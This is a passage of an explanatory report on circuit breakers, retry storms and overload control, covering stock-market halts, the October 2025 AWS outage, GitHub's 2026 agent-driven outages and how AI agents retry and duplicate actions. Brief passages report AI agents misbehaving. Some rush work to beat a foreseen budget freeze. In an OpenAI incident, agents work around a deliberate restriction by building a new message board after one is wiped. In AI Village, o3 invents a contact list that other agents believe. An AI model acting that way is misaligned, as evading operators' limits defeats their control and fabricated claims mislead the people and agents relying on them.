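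Even with a magnet effect, a breaker may do more good than harm. In a 2023 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), Chen and colleagues conclude that whether it does depends on why investors trade. A halt blocks useful trades if investors trade mainly to share risk, as when a nervous investor sells to someone better able to bear a loss, but it may protect investors who are speculating irrationally from trades that would harm them.

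Chen and colleagues report that market data support their model, but evidence from March 2020 suggests otherwise. The MWCB Working Group notes that on 11 March the index fell 6.07%, less than one percentage point short of a halt, and then rose. After the halt on 16 March, it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold and rose again. The group found no evidence of a magnet effect at either level and drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which ends trading for the day. The WFE, an industry group for exchanges, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what a rush to sell would produce.

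Those days were a weak test, however, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already fallen to their overnight limit. That left little time for a rush to develop, and almost none on 16 March. Only the halt of 18 March followed a decline during normal trading, of about two hours. The evidence suggests that a magnet effect is not inevitable when the threshold is 7% and the halt lasts 15 minutes. It is much weaker evidence about thresholds that the market reaches more often, or halts that last all day.

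### Which design choices depend on foresight

Researchers still disagree about how to set these rules. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares falling markets to bank runs and notes that the best design is often unclear. The design choices that matter in the episodes above are the threshold, the length of the pause, whether related markets stop together, and how trading resumes.

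Traders' anticipation affects the threshold more than any other design choice, because traders who know the threshold can race to sell before prices reach it. A fixed threshold can also become too strict over time. The first US thresholds were set in points on the Dow. In 1988 a fall of 250 points was a 12% loss, but the same fall became a smaller percentage loss as the index rose. Exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points in January 1997, but by October that was a loss of only 4.54%. They switched to percentages the following year. A limit of 1,000 messages an hour for a group of AI agents would also become stricter as the group grew.

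A longer pause gives people more time to check the news, but it gives traders more reason to rush to trade before it starts. US exchanges shortened the first market-wide halt from an hour in 1988 to 30 minutes in 1996, citing faster technology, and it now lasts 15 minutes. The five-second pause in 2010 was long enough for trading programs to respond, but not for most people. Traders had little to gain by rushing to avoid it, and would have struggled to anticipate it because it depended on stop-loss orders waiting in CME's computers.

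If one market closes while a related one stays open, orders can move to the open market even if no one foresaw the halt. That may have happened in 2010, when computers sent orders away from the NYSE after it had slowed trading. Traders who foresee a halt can move their orders earlier. Delays can also keep markets from halting together. In March 2020, CME staff stopped futures trading manually after hearing about each halt on a conference call. According to the MWCB Working Group, this took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

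After a halt, exchanges reopen each stock with an auction, which gathers orders and finds one price at which they can trade. The auction tests conditions before normal trading resumes, as a software breaker does in its half-open state, but it can do so without letting any trades through. On two NYSE-owned exchanges, if the price falls outside preset limits, software widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. In March 2020, ETFs whose auctions worked this way were less likely to be paused again soon after reopening. CME has since begun reopening stock-index futures five minutes before stocks, so that futures prices can guide the stock auctions.

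Like traders, AI agents may foresee a halt, since they can read the rule that triggers it in their instructions or in a shared document. Suppose ten agents share a computing budget, and a breaker freezes the budget once they have used 90% of it. An agent with an important job might start it early to avoid the freeze, and if several did so, the freeze would come sooner. Reserving a share for each agent, a form of bulkhead, would remove the reason to hurry, though as with other bulkheads, some of the reserved capacity would sit idle.

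Hiding the threshold would also make a rush harder, but it would prevent agents from preparing for a pause. The exchanges' experience suggests that preparation helps. After the halt of 9 March 2020, several members of the task force reviewing the rules questioned whether trading should halt so early in the day, but their views changed as traders gained experience. The MWCB Working Group found that stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, and attributes this partly to practice and partly to the gradual fall that preceded it. Exchanges now rehearse, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminds certain firms that they must take part in at least one industry-wide test a year. Rehearsals could check whether AI agents save their work when a pause begins, and whether they rush to finish it when they expect one.

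## Retry storms and circuit breakers in cloud services

In cloud services, programs call one another over a network, and much of the damage after a failure comes from clients (the programs making the calls) resending their failed requests. Retrying usually helps because most faults are brief or affect only some servers. But when a service is overloaded, retries can build into a retry storm, in which the repeated requests keep the service down.

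### How a brief fault becomes a lasting one

Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second, and above that rate its answers arrive so late that every request times out. Clients send 280 new requests a second and retry each failed request once. A network fault then cuts the connection for ten seconds.

| Stage | New requests per second | Retries per second | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
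| Before the fault | 280 | 0 | 280 | All succeed |
| During the fault | 280 | 280 | 560 | None reach the database |
| After the fault | 280 | 280 | 560 | All time out |
| Clients hold new requests to 140 | 140 | 140 | 280 | Requests succeed and retries stop |

Once the network is working again, the database receives nearly twice the load it can handle. Requests time out, clients repeat them, and the total stays at 560 a second. Because clients send each failing request twice, the database recovers only if new requests drop below 150 a second, about half of what it handled easily before the fault. Real services rarely fail this abruptly, but the feedback works the same way.

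Retries multiply when a request passes through several services. If a customer's click sets off a chain of five calls and each layer makes up to three attempts, the last service can receive 243 requests. To prevent this, the Amazon Builders' Library recommends retrying at only one point in the chain. A retry near the top may repeat work that lower layers have already done, so Google's chapter *Handling Overload* places the retry immediately above the service that refused the request. If that layer gives up, it returns an error that means the layers above should not retry.

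Retries can also do harm when there is no overload. A timeout doesn't show whether the service carried out the request, so repeating a payment may charge a customer twice. Amazon advises retrying such calls only if they are idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect.

### When a system can get stuck

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) grouped retry storms with other breakdowns that outlast their triggers, and called them metastable failures. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes three states. In the stable state, load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a large enough shock can tip it into the metastable failure state, where it stays overloaded and does very little useful work. The database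 in the example is vulnerable whenever it receives between 150 and 300 new requests a second.

Operators often choose to run systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache of recent answers can handle 90% of requests, which lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that some systems cannot avoid the vulnerable state.

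Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. They attribute at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents they surveyed. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, operators recovered partly by shedding load. The survey is weak evidence of how common metastable failures are overall, since companies mainly publish reports on serious outages. Some reports were so brief that the researchers had to judge whether a failure had sustained itself.

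About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35% of incidents involved a spike in load. Both the trigger and the feedback that follows can raise the load or reduce the system's capacity. In a case at Twitter, the feedback involved garbage collection, which frees memory a program no longer needs. Preventing retries would not remove this kind of feedback.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how a retry storm can keep even a single server overloaded after a surge in requests ends. The server in its example answers an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5 new ones. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. In a simulation, new requests rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds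 later.

The length of the queue explains why. With 90 requests waiting, a new one takes about nine seconds to reach the front, and by then its client is giving up. The server then works on requests that no one is waiting for, while retries keep the queue long. Estimates of the tipping point range from about 65 to 100 queued requests in different parts of the analysis.

Without retries, this server could not get stuck. It can answer half a request a second more than it receives, so it would clear a queue of 100 in about 200 seconds. Retries use up that small surplus. A modest cut in load can greatly shorten recovery time. When Alvaro and colleagues limited new requests to 8 a second, the surplus rose to two requests a second and the server recovered quickly.

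*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to cycles in which parts that would each recover on their own keep disturbing one another. In a retry storm, clients repeat requests that have gone unanswered, and the server works through everything in its queue, including repeats of requests it has already answered. Either behavior would help if the other part were working normally, but together they keep the queue full.

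The order in which a server handles requests partly determines whether such a cycle takes hold. In the researchers' simulation, a server could handle 35 requests per time step and received 30 new ones. Clients repeated unanswered requests every four steps. The server recovered from a small surge but not from a larger one. Making clients wait longer between retries prevented the failure. Answering new requests before retries can also prevent it, without the extra delay.

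A metastable failure does not always appear as overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. A trip rule based only on high load or slow responses could miss such a failure.

### Spacing out and limiting retries

Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, four and eight, up to a maximum. But if requests from a thousand clients fail at the same moment, the clients will all retry together. Engineers add jitter, a random variation in the delay, to spread out the retries.

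These delays help most when an overload is short. In *What is Backoff For?*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2022) explains that the effect of delays in a long overload depends on the clients. If a few programs each finish one request before starting the next, a delay also postpones their new requests, so the load falls. But if a million people each visit a website once a day, delaying one person's retry doesn't delay anyone else's first request. The delay only moves work to a later time, and the postponed retries may slow recovery.

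Brooker's conclusion seems to conflict with the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, in which backoff prevented the failure. The difference is probably in the load after the surge. The simulated server could then handle more than the new requests it received, so spacing out the retries gave it time to clear the backlog. Brooker describes continuing overload, in which the server may have no spare capacity later for the delayed retries.

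Clients that share a quota cannot see how much of it the others are using. Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025), in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, found that simple exponential backoff caused excessive retries in this situation. AI agents that reach a language-model server through the same company account could have the same problem.

A retry budget limits the number of retries. At Google, each request gets at most three attempts, and a client can retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When a data center is refusing most of its traffic, the three-attempt limit alone allows the load to grow almost threefold. According to Google, adding the 10% limit holds the load to about 1.1 times its original level.

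Even this might not be enough for the database in the example. A 10% budget would reduce its load from 560 to about 308 requests a second, still slightly above its limit of 300. It would recover only if new requests stayed below about 270 a second, so operators have to leave some spare capacity for the retries they allow.

A token bucket ties the retry budget to successful calls. Each retry uses a token, and in Brooker's example each success adds a tenth of a token. A client calling a healthy service can retry occasional failures, but a long run of failures empties the bucket. If the database stopped answering, no new tokens would arrive, retries would stop once the bucket was empty, and the load would fall back to 280. AWS's *Retry behavior*, a guide to its software development kits, lists exponential backoff with jitter and a retry quota as the default.

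### Refusing requests

Retry budgets don't help when first attempts alone are enough to overload a service. The service can reject some of them, but rejecting a simple lookup can take nearly as much work as answering it. Google warns that a server may become overloaded while spending most of its processing time rejecting requests.

Google's client-side throttling stops some requests before they reach the network. Each client keeps a two-minute record of how many requests its application has tried to make and how many the service has accepted. It then drops each new request with a probability of

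max(0, (requests − *K* × accepts) / (requests + 1)).

The formula appears in this form in Apache Beam's *Source code for apache_beam.io.components.adaptive_throttler*, part of a toolkit for processing data. Google generally sets *K* to 2, so a client starts dropping requests when the service accepts fewer than half. For a client whose application has tried to make 1,000 requests, the formula gives these results:

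| Requests accepted | Chance of dropping the next request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% |
| 500 | 0% |
| 400 | About 20% |
| 100 | About 80% |
| 0 | About 99.9% |

The request count includes requests the client has dropped. If the service accepts 400 of every 1,000 requests, the client sends about 800, and if it accepts 100, the client sends about 200. In both cases the service refuses about one request for each one it accepts. Setting *K* to 1.1 would reduce this to one refusal for every ten acceptances, but clients would take longer to detect a recovery.

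The 1 in the denominator keeps the probability below 100%, so some requests can still get through even if the service has accepted none for two minutes. The client is always testing the service, whereas a circuit breaker tests it only when half-open. The method works less well for clients that make few requests, because they have little data on the service's condition.

Load shedding takes place at the service itself. In a guide to handling overload, AWS explains that load shedding can keep the amount of useful work steady as demand rises, but generally affects customers indiscriminately. Quotas can instead restrict the customer causing the overload. Google also gives each request one of four levels of importance. When a customer runs out of quota, the service refuses requests at one level only if it is already refusing all requests at the levels below. Any further requests a service makes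 to complete a job normally keep the original request's level, so a background job does not become urgent partway down the chain.

Even accepted requests can waste capacity. If a service always takes the oldest request first, it may work through a long queue of requests whose clients have already given up, as happened in Alvaro and colleagues' simulation. AWS either limits the queue's length or takes the newest request first, because that request's client is more likely to still be waiting.

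### Brooker's objection to circuit breakers

A circuit breaker relieves an overloaded service more completely because it blocks first attempts as well as retries. If every client of the database had one, the breakers could cut its load from 560 requests a second to zero and then send trial calls to check whether it had recovered.

Brooker (2022) argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that a circuit breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. Engineers divide large services so that one part can fail while the others keep working. Brooker builds this more general objection on the problem Microsoft describes, of a single breaker in front of a divided database. In his example, an event for people called Aaron overloads the part that holds names beginning with A–H. Tripping the breaker also cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose names are stored in other parts, but leaving it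 closed gives the overloaded part no protection.

To avoid this, a breaker would need to predict whether a particular call is likely to work. Brooker argues that clients generally don't know enough about a service's internal structure to predict this, and mostly shouldn't. The Amazon Builders' Library adds that circuit breakers make a system switch between two kinds of behavior, which is hard to test and can considerably lengthen recovery.

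A circuit breaker that covers only part of a service can reduce the damage. Amazon's Mike Haken, quoted by InfoQ (2025), says the company's own breakers usually work this way and follow the divisions along which it expects failures. In Brooker's example, that would mean a separate breaker for each part of the database. This is easier when one company runs both the client and the service, because an outside client may not know where the divisions are or when they change.

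Other engineers suggested that a breaker could block only retries and let every first attempt through. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, compared this design with a token bucket in a simulation of 100 clients calling a service that failed at random. The breaker allowed retries at low failure rates and added no load at high ones. But it began tripping at about half the intended failure rate because each client estimated the failure rate from only its own small sample of calls.

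Spreading the same traffic across 1,000 clients made the problem worse. The breakers tripped so early that clients made almost no retries. The token buckets hardly limited retries, because each client started with a full bucket and made too few calls to empty it. The simulation did not include overload, so it shows how much extra traffic each method creates but not whether an overloaded service would recover. AI agents could still face a similar problem if a system starts a new agent for each task and each keeps its own count of failures, because no single agent may make enough calls for a reliable trip rule. Sharing the count among agents would help, but it would add complexity and another common dependency.

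The harm from a false trip also depends on whether the client has an alternative. In an example from *Napkin Problem 11*, a website that can't reach its store of login sessions treats visitors as logged out, so they can still read the pages. Slack's internal system for testing and releasing code uses circuit breakers that can postpone or drop jobs. Postponing a test is usually much less serious than refusing a customer's payment. Brooker's objection is therefore strongest when one breaker covers a divided service that its clients cannot do without.

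### Bulkheads and shuffle sharding

One kind of software bulkhead divides a program's threads, each of which handles one task at a time, into groups. Suppose a website has 100 threads and makes 20 calls a second to a payment service. If each call takes a tenth of a second, the calls occupy two threads on average. If the service slows and each call takes ten seconds, they would need 200 threads (20 × 10). All 100 threads would soon be waiting for the payment service, and even pages unrelated to payments would stop loading.

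Giving the payment service its own pool of 20 threads would leave the other 80 free. Once the 20 were busy, the website could refuse further payments immediately and keep its other pages working. But normally, about 18 of the 20 threads would sit idle.

Larger bulkheads divide the service itself. In a cell-based design, each cell is a separate copy of the service that handles some of the customers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a service with eight servers and a customer whose requests crash any server that handles them. If every server handles all the customers, these requests crash one server after another until the whole service fails. Splitting the servers into four separate pairs would limit the failure to a quarter of the customers.

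Shuffle sharding reduces the overlap between customers by assigning them different combinations of servers. Eight servers can form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). If customers are spread evenly across these pairs, the failure of both servers in one pair cuts off only 1 in 28 customers.

Of the 28 pairs, 12 still lose one of their two servers and 15 lose neither. Customers in those 12 pairs can continue only if their clients retry on the other server, so a strict limit on retries could undermine the bulkhead. The surviving servers also need spare capacity. If every pair sends equal traffic, the six surviving servers would have to handle the work of 27 pairs, or 4.5 each. That is about 29% more than the 3.5 each handled before the failure.

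AWS developed shuffle sharding for Route 53, its DNS service, which translates internet names into network addresses. Route 53 assigns each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers, so the other domains can keep working when one is attacked.

Shuffle sharding works when a failure follows one customer's requests. It offers no protection if all the customers depend on the same faulty component.

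### The AWS outage of October 2025

A faulty DNS record started an outage at AWS late on 19 October 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025), users lost access to ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that updates DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

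Three copies of this software worked independently so that one could fail without stopping the others. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with a much older set. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that older set. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the database's main address in the Northern Virginia region became an empty record, and the automated system could not repair it. The three copies did not protect against this fault because they all changed the same record.

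Some divisions held. Rented servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. But Redshift, a data-analysis service, looked up users with a certain kind of login through Northern Virginia, so those users temporarily could not run queries anywhere in the world. Hidden dependencies like this one can let a failure spread past a bulkhead that appears complete.

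Engineers restored the DNS record at 2:25 a.m., but EC2, the service that rents out servers, did not recover. Its management software keeps a lease, a regularly renewed record of control, for each physical server. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. The software tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and it then added new attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure.

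AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management software, which cleared its queues. By 5:28 a.m. the software had renewed all the leases. EC2 had stayed stuck for about as long as the database outage had lasted.

The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new servers. EC2 could start servers again, but many could not yet communicate. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, checked the new servers before their settings had arrived. Some checks therefore failed and then passed a little later, even though the servers and load balancers were healthy. Automatic rules repeatedly removed the affected ones from service and put them back.

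This extra activity overloaded the health-checking system. The resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which withdrew capacity from whole groups of data centers, and some customers no longer had enough healthy capacity for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

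Other services also reconnected gradually. Engineers began to lift the limits on EC2 requests at 11:23 a.m. and finished at 1:50 p.m. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, postponed background jobs so it could first serve requests that someone was waiting on. It finished the postponed jobs at 2:15 p.m.

The outage also exposed a weakness in checks that detect only failed calls. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if calls to it failed. During the outage, the system returned invalid information instead, so the site blocked legitimate users.

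AWS plans to test the recovery of EC2's management software and to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue. It is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. This helps because when many servers appear to fail together, the problem may be with the checks. With a similar limit of one agent at a time, the circuit breaker in the earlier invoice-checking example would have removed the agent that crashed and left the two slower ones working.

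## Overload and retries when the callers are AI agents

In 2026 GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, ran short of capacity as programmers handed more of their work to AI agents. Its chief technology officer reported that commits, or saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August (Fedorov, 2026, *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*). Hüber reported 7.4 billion for September in *GitHub*, an article on the German technology site ComputerBase, though the jump may partly reflect a different way of counting.

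GitHub attributes the growth mainly to agents. In an April post, which Enggist reproduced, it wrote that development with agents had accelerated sharply since late December 2025, and that it now needed to plan for thirty times its existing capacity instead of ten. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) in September, up from 17% in March. The figures include only the agents GitHub could detect.

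Agents had a smaller role in an outside count from earlier in the year. According to AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026), public commits rose from 27.7 million a week in late September 2025 to 57.8 million in mid-March 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 180,000 of the September commits and 2.6 million of the March ones, accounting for about 8% of the increase. The true share was probably higher, because programmers may have published agents' work under their own names.

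Some observers blame agents for GitHub's outages. ITWriting's *GitHub reliability and scalability* blames AI and how much GitHub gives away free. GitHub's incident reports describe full databases, missing limits and faulty retries, and do not name agents as the cause. Both accounts could be true, since agents could have added the load that exposed those weaknesses.

### How the overload spread at GitHub

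On 17 August, parts of GitHub failed for 7 hours and 47 minutes. According to GitHub's status report, copied in Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), traffic reached a new peak at a data center in the central United States. A sidecar, a helper program that handles a service's network traffic, reached its limit on simultaneous requests. The software that should have added capacity monitored only the main service, so it added none. Requests backed up until four load balancers reached their own limits, which slowed the shared system for checking logins. About 20% of web requests failed at the peak. Other parts of GitHub resent failed requests and made the overload worse.

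Engineers paused the four load balancers, and most services recovered by 16:36 UTC. But the slow replies had triggered a hidden bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which made it repeat requests for access to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. These requests rose from their usual 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers had to refuse them and then let them back in gradually, and Copilot's access service did not fully recover until 21:02. The retry loop outlasted its trigger, as in a metastable failure, but it came from ordinary code in an editor rather than from an agent choosing to retry.

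Hochstein (2026) points out in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* that engineers could not have repaired everyone's editor during the outage, so they had to stop the requests at the server. A company whose service receives calls from other people's agents is in the same position.

On 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a database behind GitHub Actions, which tests and builds code automatically. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its availability report for that month that it had no automatic circuit breaker to reduce incoming work when the database first showed strain. It did limit the rate of incoming work, but the limits were about 10% too high, according to *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* (Hochstein, 2026). An error of that size can make a limit useless. If a database can handle 1,000 writes a second and the limit is 1,100, steady demand at the limit adds 6,000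 writes to the backlog every minute.

Tighter throttling and restarts made the service healthy again at 15:45 UTC. Engineers then took almost an hour and a half to raise the limits, because they no longer trusted the original settings. Hochstein notes that engineers who throttle a service are deliberately making it worse for users while it recovers. GitHub has since planned an automatic circuit breaker.

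GitHub's outage on 5 October 2026 began with a partial network failure between one region and its databases. Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026) describes how the service that assigns jobs waited for each call to time out, and the waiting calls piled up until the service ran out of memory. Jobs then moved to a healthy region, which lacked the capacity for them and began to fail too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own machines failed to start within five minutes. A shorter timeout or a circuit breaker could have stopped the calls from piling up, but only spare capacity could have protected the second region.

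Two other incidents show that how far a failure spreads depends on where a compartment's boundaries are. On 9 April, one installation of Copilot's coding agent reached a rate limit meant to contain a single customer's traffic, and a bug applied the limit to every user. GitHub (2026) reported that this delayed about 84% of requests to start an agent, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15–40 seconds. On 29 July, a service at a single site ran out of memory, but the damage stayed at that site, and about 2% of workflows were delayed (GitHub, *Incident with Actions*, 2026).

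Fedorov described the August outages as failures of capacity and said GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who wrote about overload protection at Google, disagreed in a comment quoted in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026). Forero Cuervo argued that no system has infinite capacity, so the real fault was that GitHub collapsed when demand exceeded its capacity, and recommended load shedding, client-side throttling and isolation between customers. GitHub plans to add capacity and improve overload protection. New hardware alone may not keep up if agents can double the load in four months.

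### An experiment on an overloaded language-model server

Agents also put load on the servers that run their language models. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how such a server recovers from a surge when its clients retry. They ran vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, on a single graphics processor (GPU) and repeated the main tests with three open models.

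Calls normally arrived at 60% of the server's capacity. For 107 seconds, the researchers raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity, then returned it to 60% for twelve minutes. Each client gave up after 120 seconds and could retry three times. The surge left about 182 seconds of work in the queue (1.7 × 107), so a call that arrived as the surge ended would time out.

Without retries, the server recovered in eight or nine minutes when running Qwen2.5-7B, the model the researchers studied most closely. With retries, none of the calls that arrived after the surge got a response. Clients attempted each call four times, which raised the load from 60% to 240% of capacity. The server kept working at nearly full speed, but on calls that clients had stopped waiting for.

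The server can cancel a call once its client gives up. This raised the share of delivered calls to 13–38%, depending on the model, but did not restore normal service in any run.

The queue explains most of this. It always held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry reached the front just as its time ran out. The retries that the server did start typically had less than half a second left. The server began reading the prompt, the client gave up, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Of the prompt text that the server processed, 79–85% belonged to calls it later cancelled. Cancelling saved nothing for roughly 25–50% of this text, because the server had already sent it to the GPU. vLLM sends work to the GPU in steps, and a step runs to the end once sent.

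These wasted calls can also distort the load measurements a circuit breaker uses. vLLM's usual counter of processed text includes a prompt only after the model has produced its first word of output, so it missed a third to a half of the work. A breaker that trips based on that counter could treat an overloaded server as partly idle.

Zhang and Wang then tried two ways of limiting retries. One was a retry budget like Google's, which capped retries at 10% of first attempts. The other merged duplicates, so if the server was still working on a call, the retry joined that work and received its answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B without cancellation. "Later calls" are those that arrived at least two minutes after the surge.

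| Control | Surge calls delivered | Later calls delivered within two minutes | Later calls delivered at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51–53% | 0% | 0% |
| Retry budget | 51–54% | 78–82% | 82–85% |
| Merging duplicates | 100% | 83–90% | 100% |

Both methods restored service, but the budget did almost nothing to help calls caught in the surge. With merging, all of those calls completed, though nearly half were late. Merging works only while the original work is still running. When the server cancelled calls immediately, retries had nothing to join and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this, because clients always retried within three seconds.

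The better choice depends on the job. The researchers' combination of the budget and cancellation delivered 99% of later calls within two minutes, compared with 89% for merging with the ten-second wait. Someone chatting with a model may prefer a quick refusal to a late answer, but an agent halfway through a long task usually needs the answer even if it is late.

The size of the surge also mattered. All three models recovered despite retries when the surge left 54 seconds of work in the queue, well below the 120-second timeout. Longer timeouts would therefore make this kind of collapse less likely, but an agent would take longer to notice a failed server.

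In the test, new calls kept arriving whether or not the server had answered earlier ones. That is less realistic for a fixed group of agents that each finish one call before starting the next, because they would slow down when the server did. Brooker noted the same of ordinary clients. The test is more realistic for a service where people or schedules keep starting new agents during an outage.

### How an agent's retry differs from a program's

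If the language-model server is down, an agent cannot decide whether to retry, because deciding would require a call to the same server. The harness has to handle the failure with ordinary code. When the model works but a tool fails, the harness adds the error message to the model's input, and the agent decides what to do next.

The model's retries can multiply other retries that are hidden from the model. Suppose the software that connects an agent to a flight-search tool makes three attempts before it reports an error. If every attempt fails and the model tries the tool four times, the tool receives 12 requests. If the agent then gives up and passes the job to a second agent that does the same, the total rises to 24.

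An agent may also repeat an action that has already succeeded. An ordinary program usually resends an identical request, which a server may recognize as a duplicate. A model writes its request from scratch each time and may change the wording or the order of the steps, so the repeat can look like a new job to the server.

A failed attempt also stays in the agent's context, the text the model reads before each step. Suppose an overloaded flight-search tool wrongly returns an empty list for Tuesday. The agent concludes that there are no Tuesday flights and starts planning for Wednesday. The tool recovers a minute later, but the agent has no reason to search Tuesday again. A program that repeated the search would have found the flights.

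Failed attempts also make later calls more expensive. If each one adds 1,500 tokens (short pieces of text) to the context, ten add 15,000, which is more than the average prompt of 12,000 in Zhang and Wang's experiment. The harness can replace old errors with a short note, as long as the note includes what failed and any warning that an action, such as a payment, may have gone through. Without that information, the agent may repeat the mistake or pay twice.

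Finally, an agent may look for another route. This often helps, as when it finds the same flight through a second search tool. But if a breaker cuts off the first tool for a thousand agents, they may all turn to the second and overload it. An agent may also treat a deliberate restriction as a fault to work around. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, wiping the agents' message board did not stop new agents from building another.

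### Preventing a duplicate payment

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $1,200 for invoice 4417.

- **10:00:00.** The agent sends the payment request to the bank.
- **10:00:03.** The bank pays the supplier, but a network fault loses its reply.
- **10:00:30.** The request times out, and the agent receives an error.
- **10:00:40.** The agent writes a new request. The bank pays again, and the supplier now has $2,400.

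An idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request, prevents this. The bank stores the label with the result of the payment. If another request arrives with the same label, the bank returns the stored result without paying again. At 10:00:40, the agent would learn that the payment had gone through at 10:00:03.

The key works only if both requests carry it. If the harness makes a new key for every tool call, the agent's second request would have a different key and the bank would pay twice. It is safer to tie the key to the job, for example "pay-invoice-4417", and store it outside the model's context. An agent that restarts, or another agent that takes over the job, will then use the same key. If the company pays the invoice in two installments, each needs its own key, or the bank will treat the second as a repeat.

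Merging duplicate calls to a language model requires a label that stays the same across retries, and developers cannot assume that standard software adds one. Zhang and Wang found that OpenAI's Python software numbered its retries but sent such a label only if the developer had added it.

Checking before retrying is weaker protection than using a key. The agent could ask the bank for a list of recent payments, but a payment made at 10:00:03 might not appear until 10:01. Two agents could also check at the same moment, find nothing and both pay. Checking is still worthwhile when a service does not accept keys, provided the agent first waits long enough for the record to be up to date.

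Neither method is enough if the agent switches to another form of payment. After the bank transfer times out, it might pay the supplier by credit card, and the card company has no record of the bank's key. The harness can mark invoice 4417 as "payment in progress" before it allows any payment, then block every other form of payment until the bank confirms whether the transfer went through or a person decides what to do.

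### Which limits belong outside the model

Limits on the number of requests belong in the harness or at the service, because a model decides whether to retry using only its context, which doesn't show that 500 other agents are about to do the same. A retry budget can limit their combined retries if the agents share it. The service also needs its own limits, since it may have no control over the software its callers run.

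A rate limit should apply to the whole job or customer as well as to each agent. If each agent may make 60 calls a minute, a coordinator that starts 20 workers raises the job's limit from 60 calls a minute to 1,260. Counting all 21 agents' calls against one account's limit prevents this. But reaching that limit must block only that account's agents. Otherwise one customer's busy agents could block everyone else's, as happened with GitHub's faulty limit in April.

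The order of the checks also matters. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a server that applied the retry budget first refused more than a thousand retries per run, over half of which could have joined work already in progress. When the server checked for that work first, it refused none, and with Qwen2.5-7B it delivered 8–15 percentage points more of the later calls.

The model is better placed to make choices that depend on the job's purpose. It can judge whether yesterday's exchange rate is good enough, whether a customer would rather wait or take a different flight, or whether an error means that it entered a date in the wrong format. It needs accurate error messages to do this. An agent that receives "The search tool is overloaded; no calls for five minutes" can plan other work, while one that receives only "search failed" is likely to try again. If a bank's reply is lost, the correct message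 is "payment status unknown" rather than "payment failed", because the payment may have gone through.

Fixed limits will sometimes stop useful work, such as when an agent needs one more call to finish a job that has already taken three hours. The harness can let the agent request an exception and explain why, but other software or a person should decide whether to grant it, since every agent held up by the same outage could make a similar case.

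## Quarantining false claims passed between agents

In AI Village, o3 invented a contact list, and the other agents searched for it because they believed o3. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* explains that o3 made things up more often than the other agents, which tended to take its claims at face value and save them to their memories. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to "rebuild" the list from its own mailbox, but the result contained only the agents themselves and the project's help desk.

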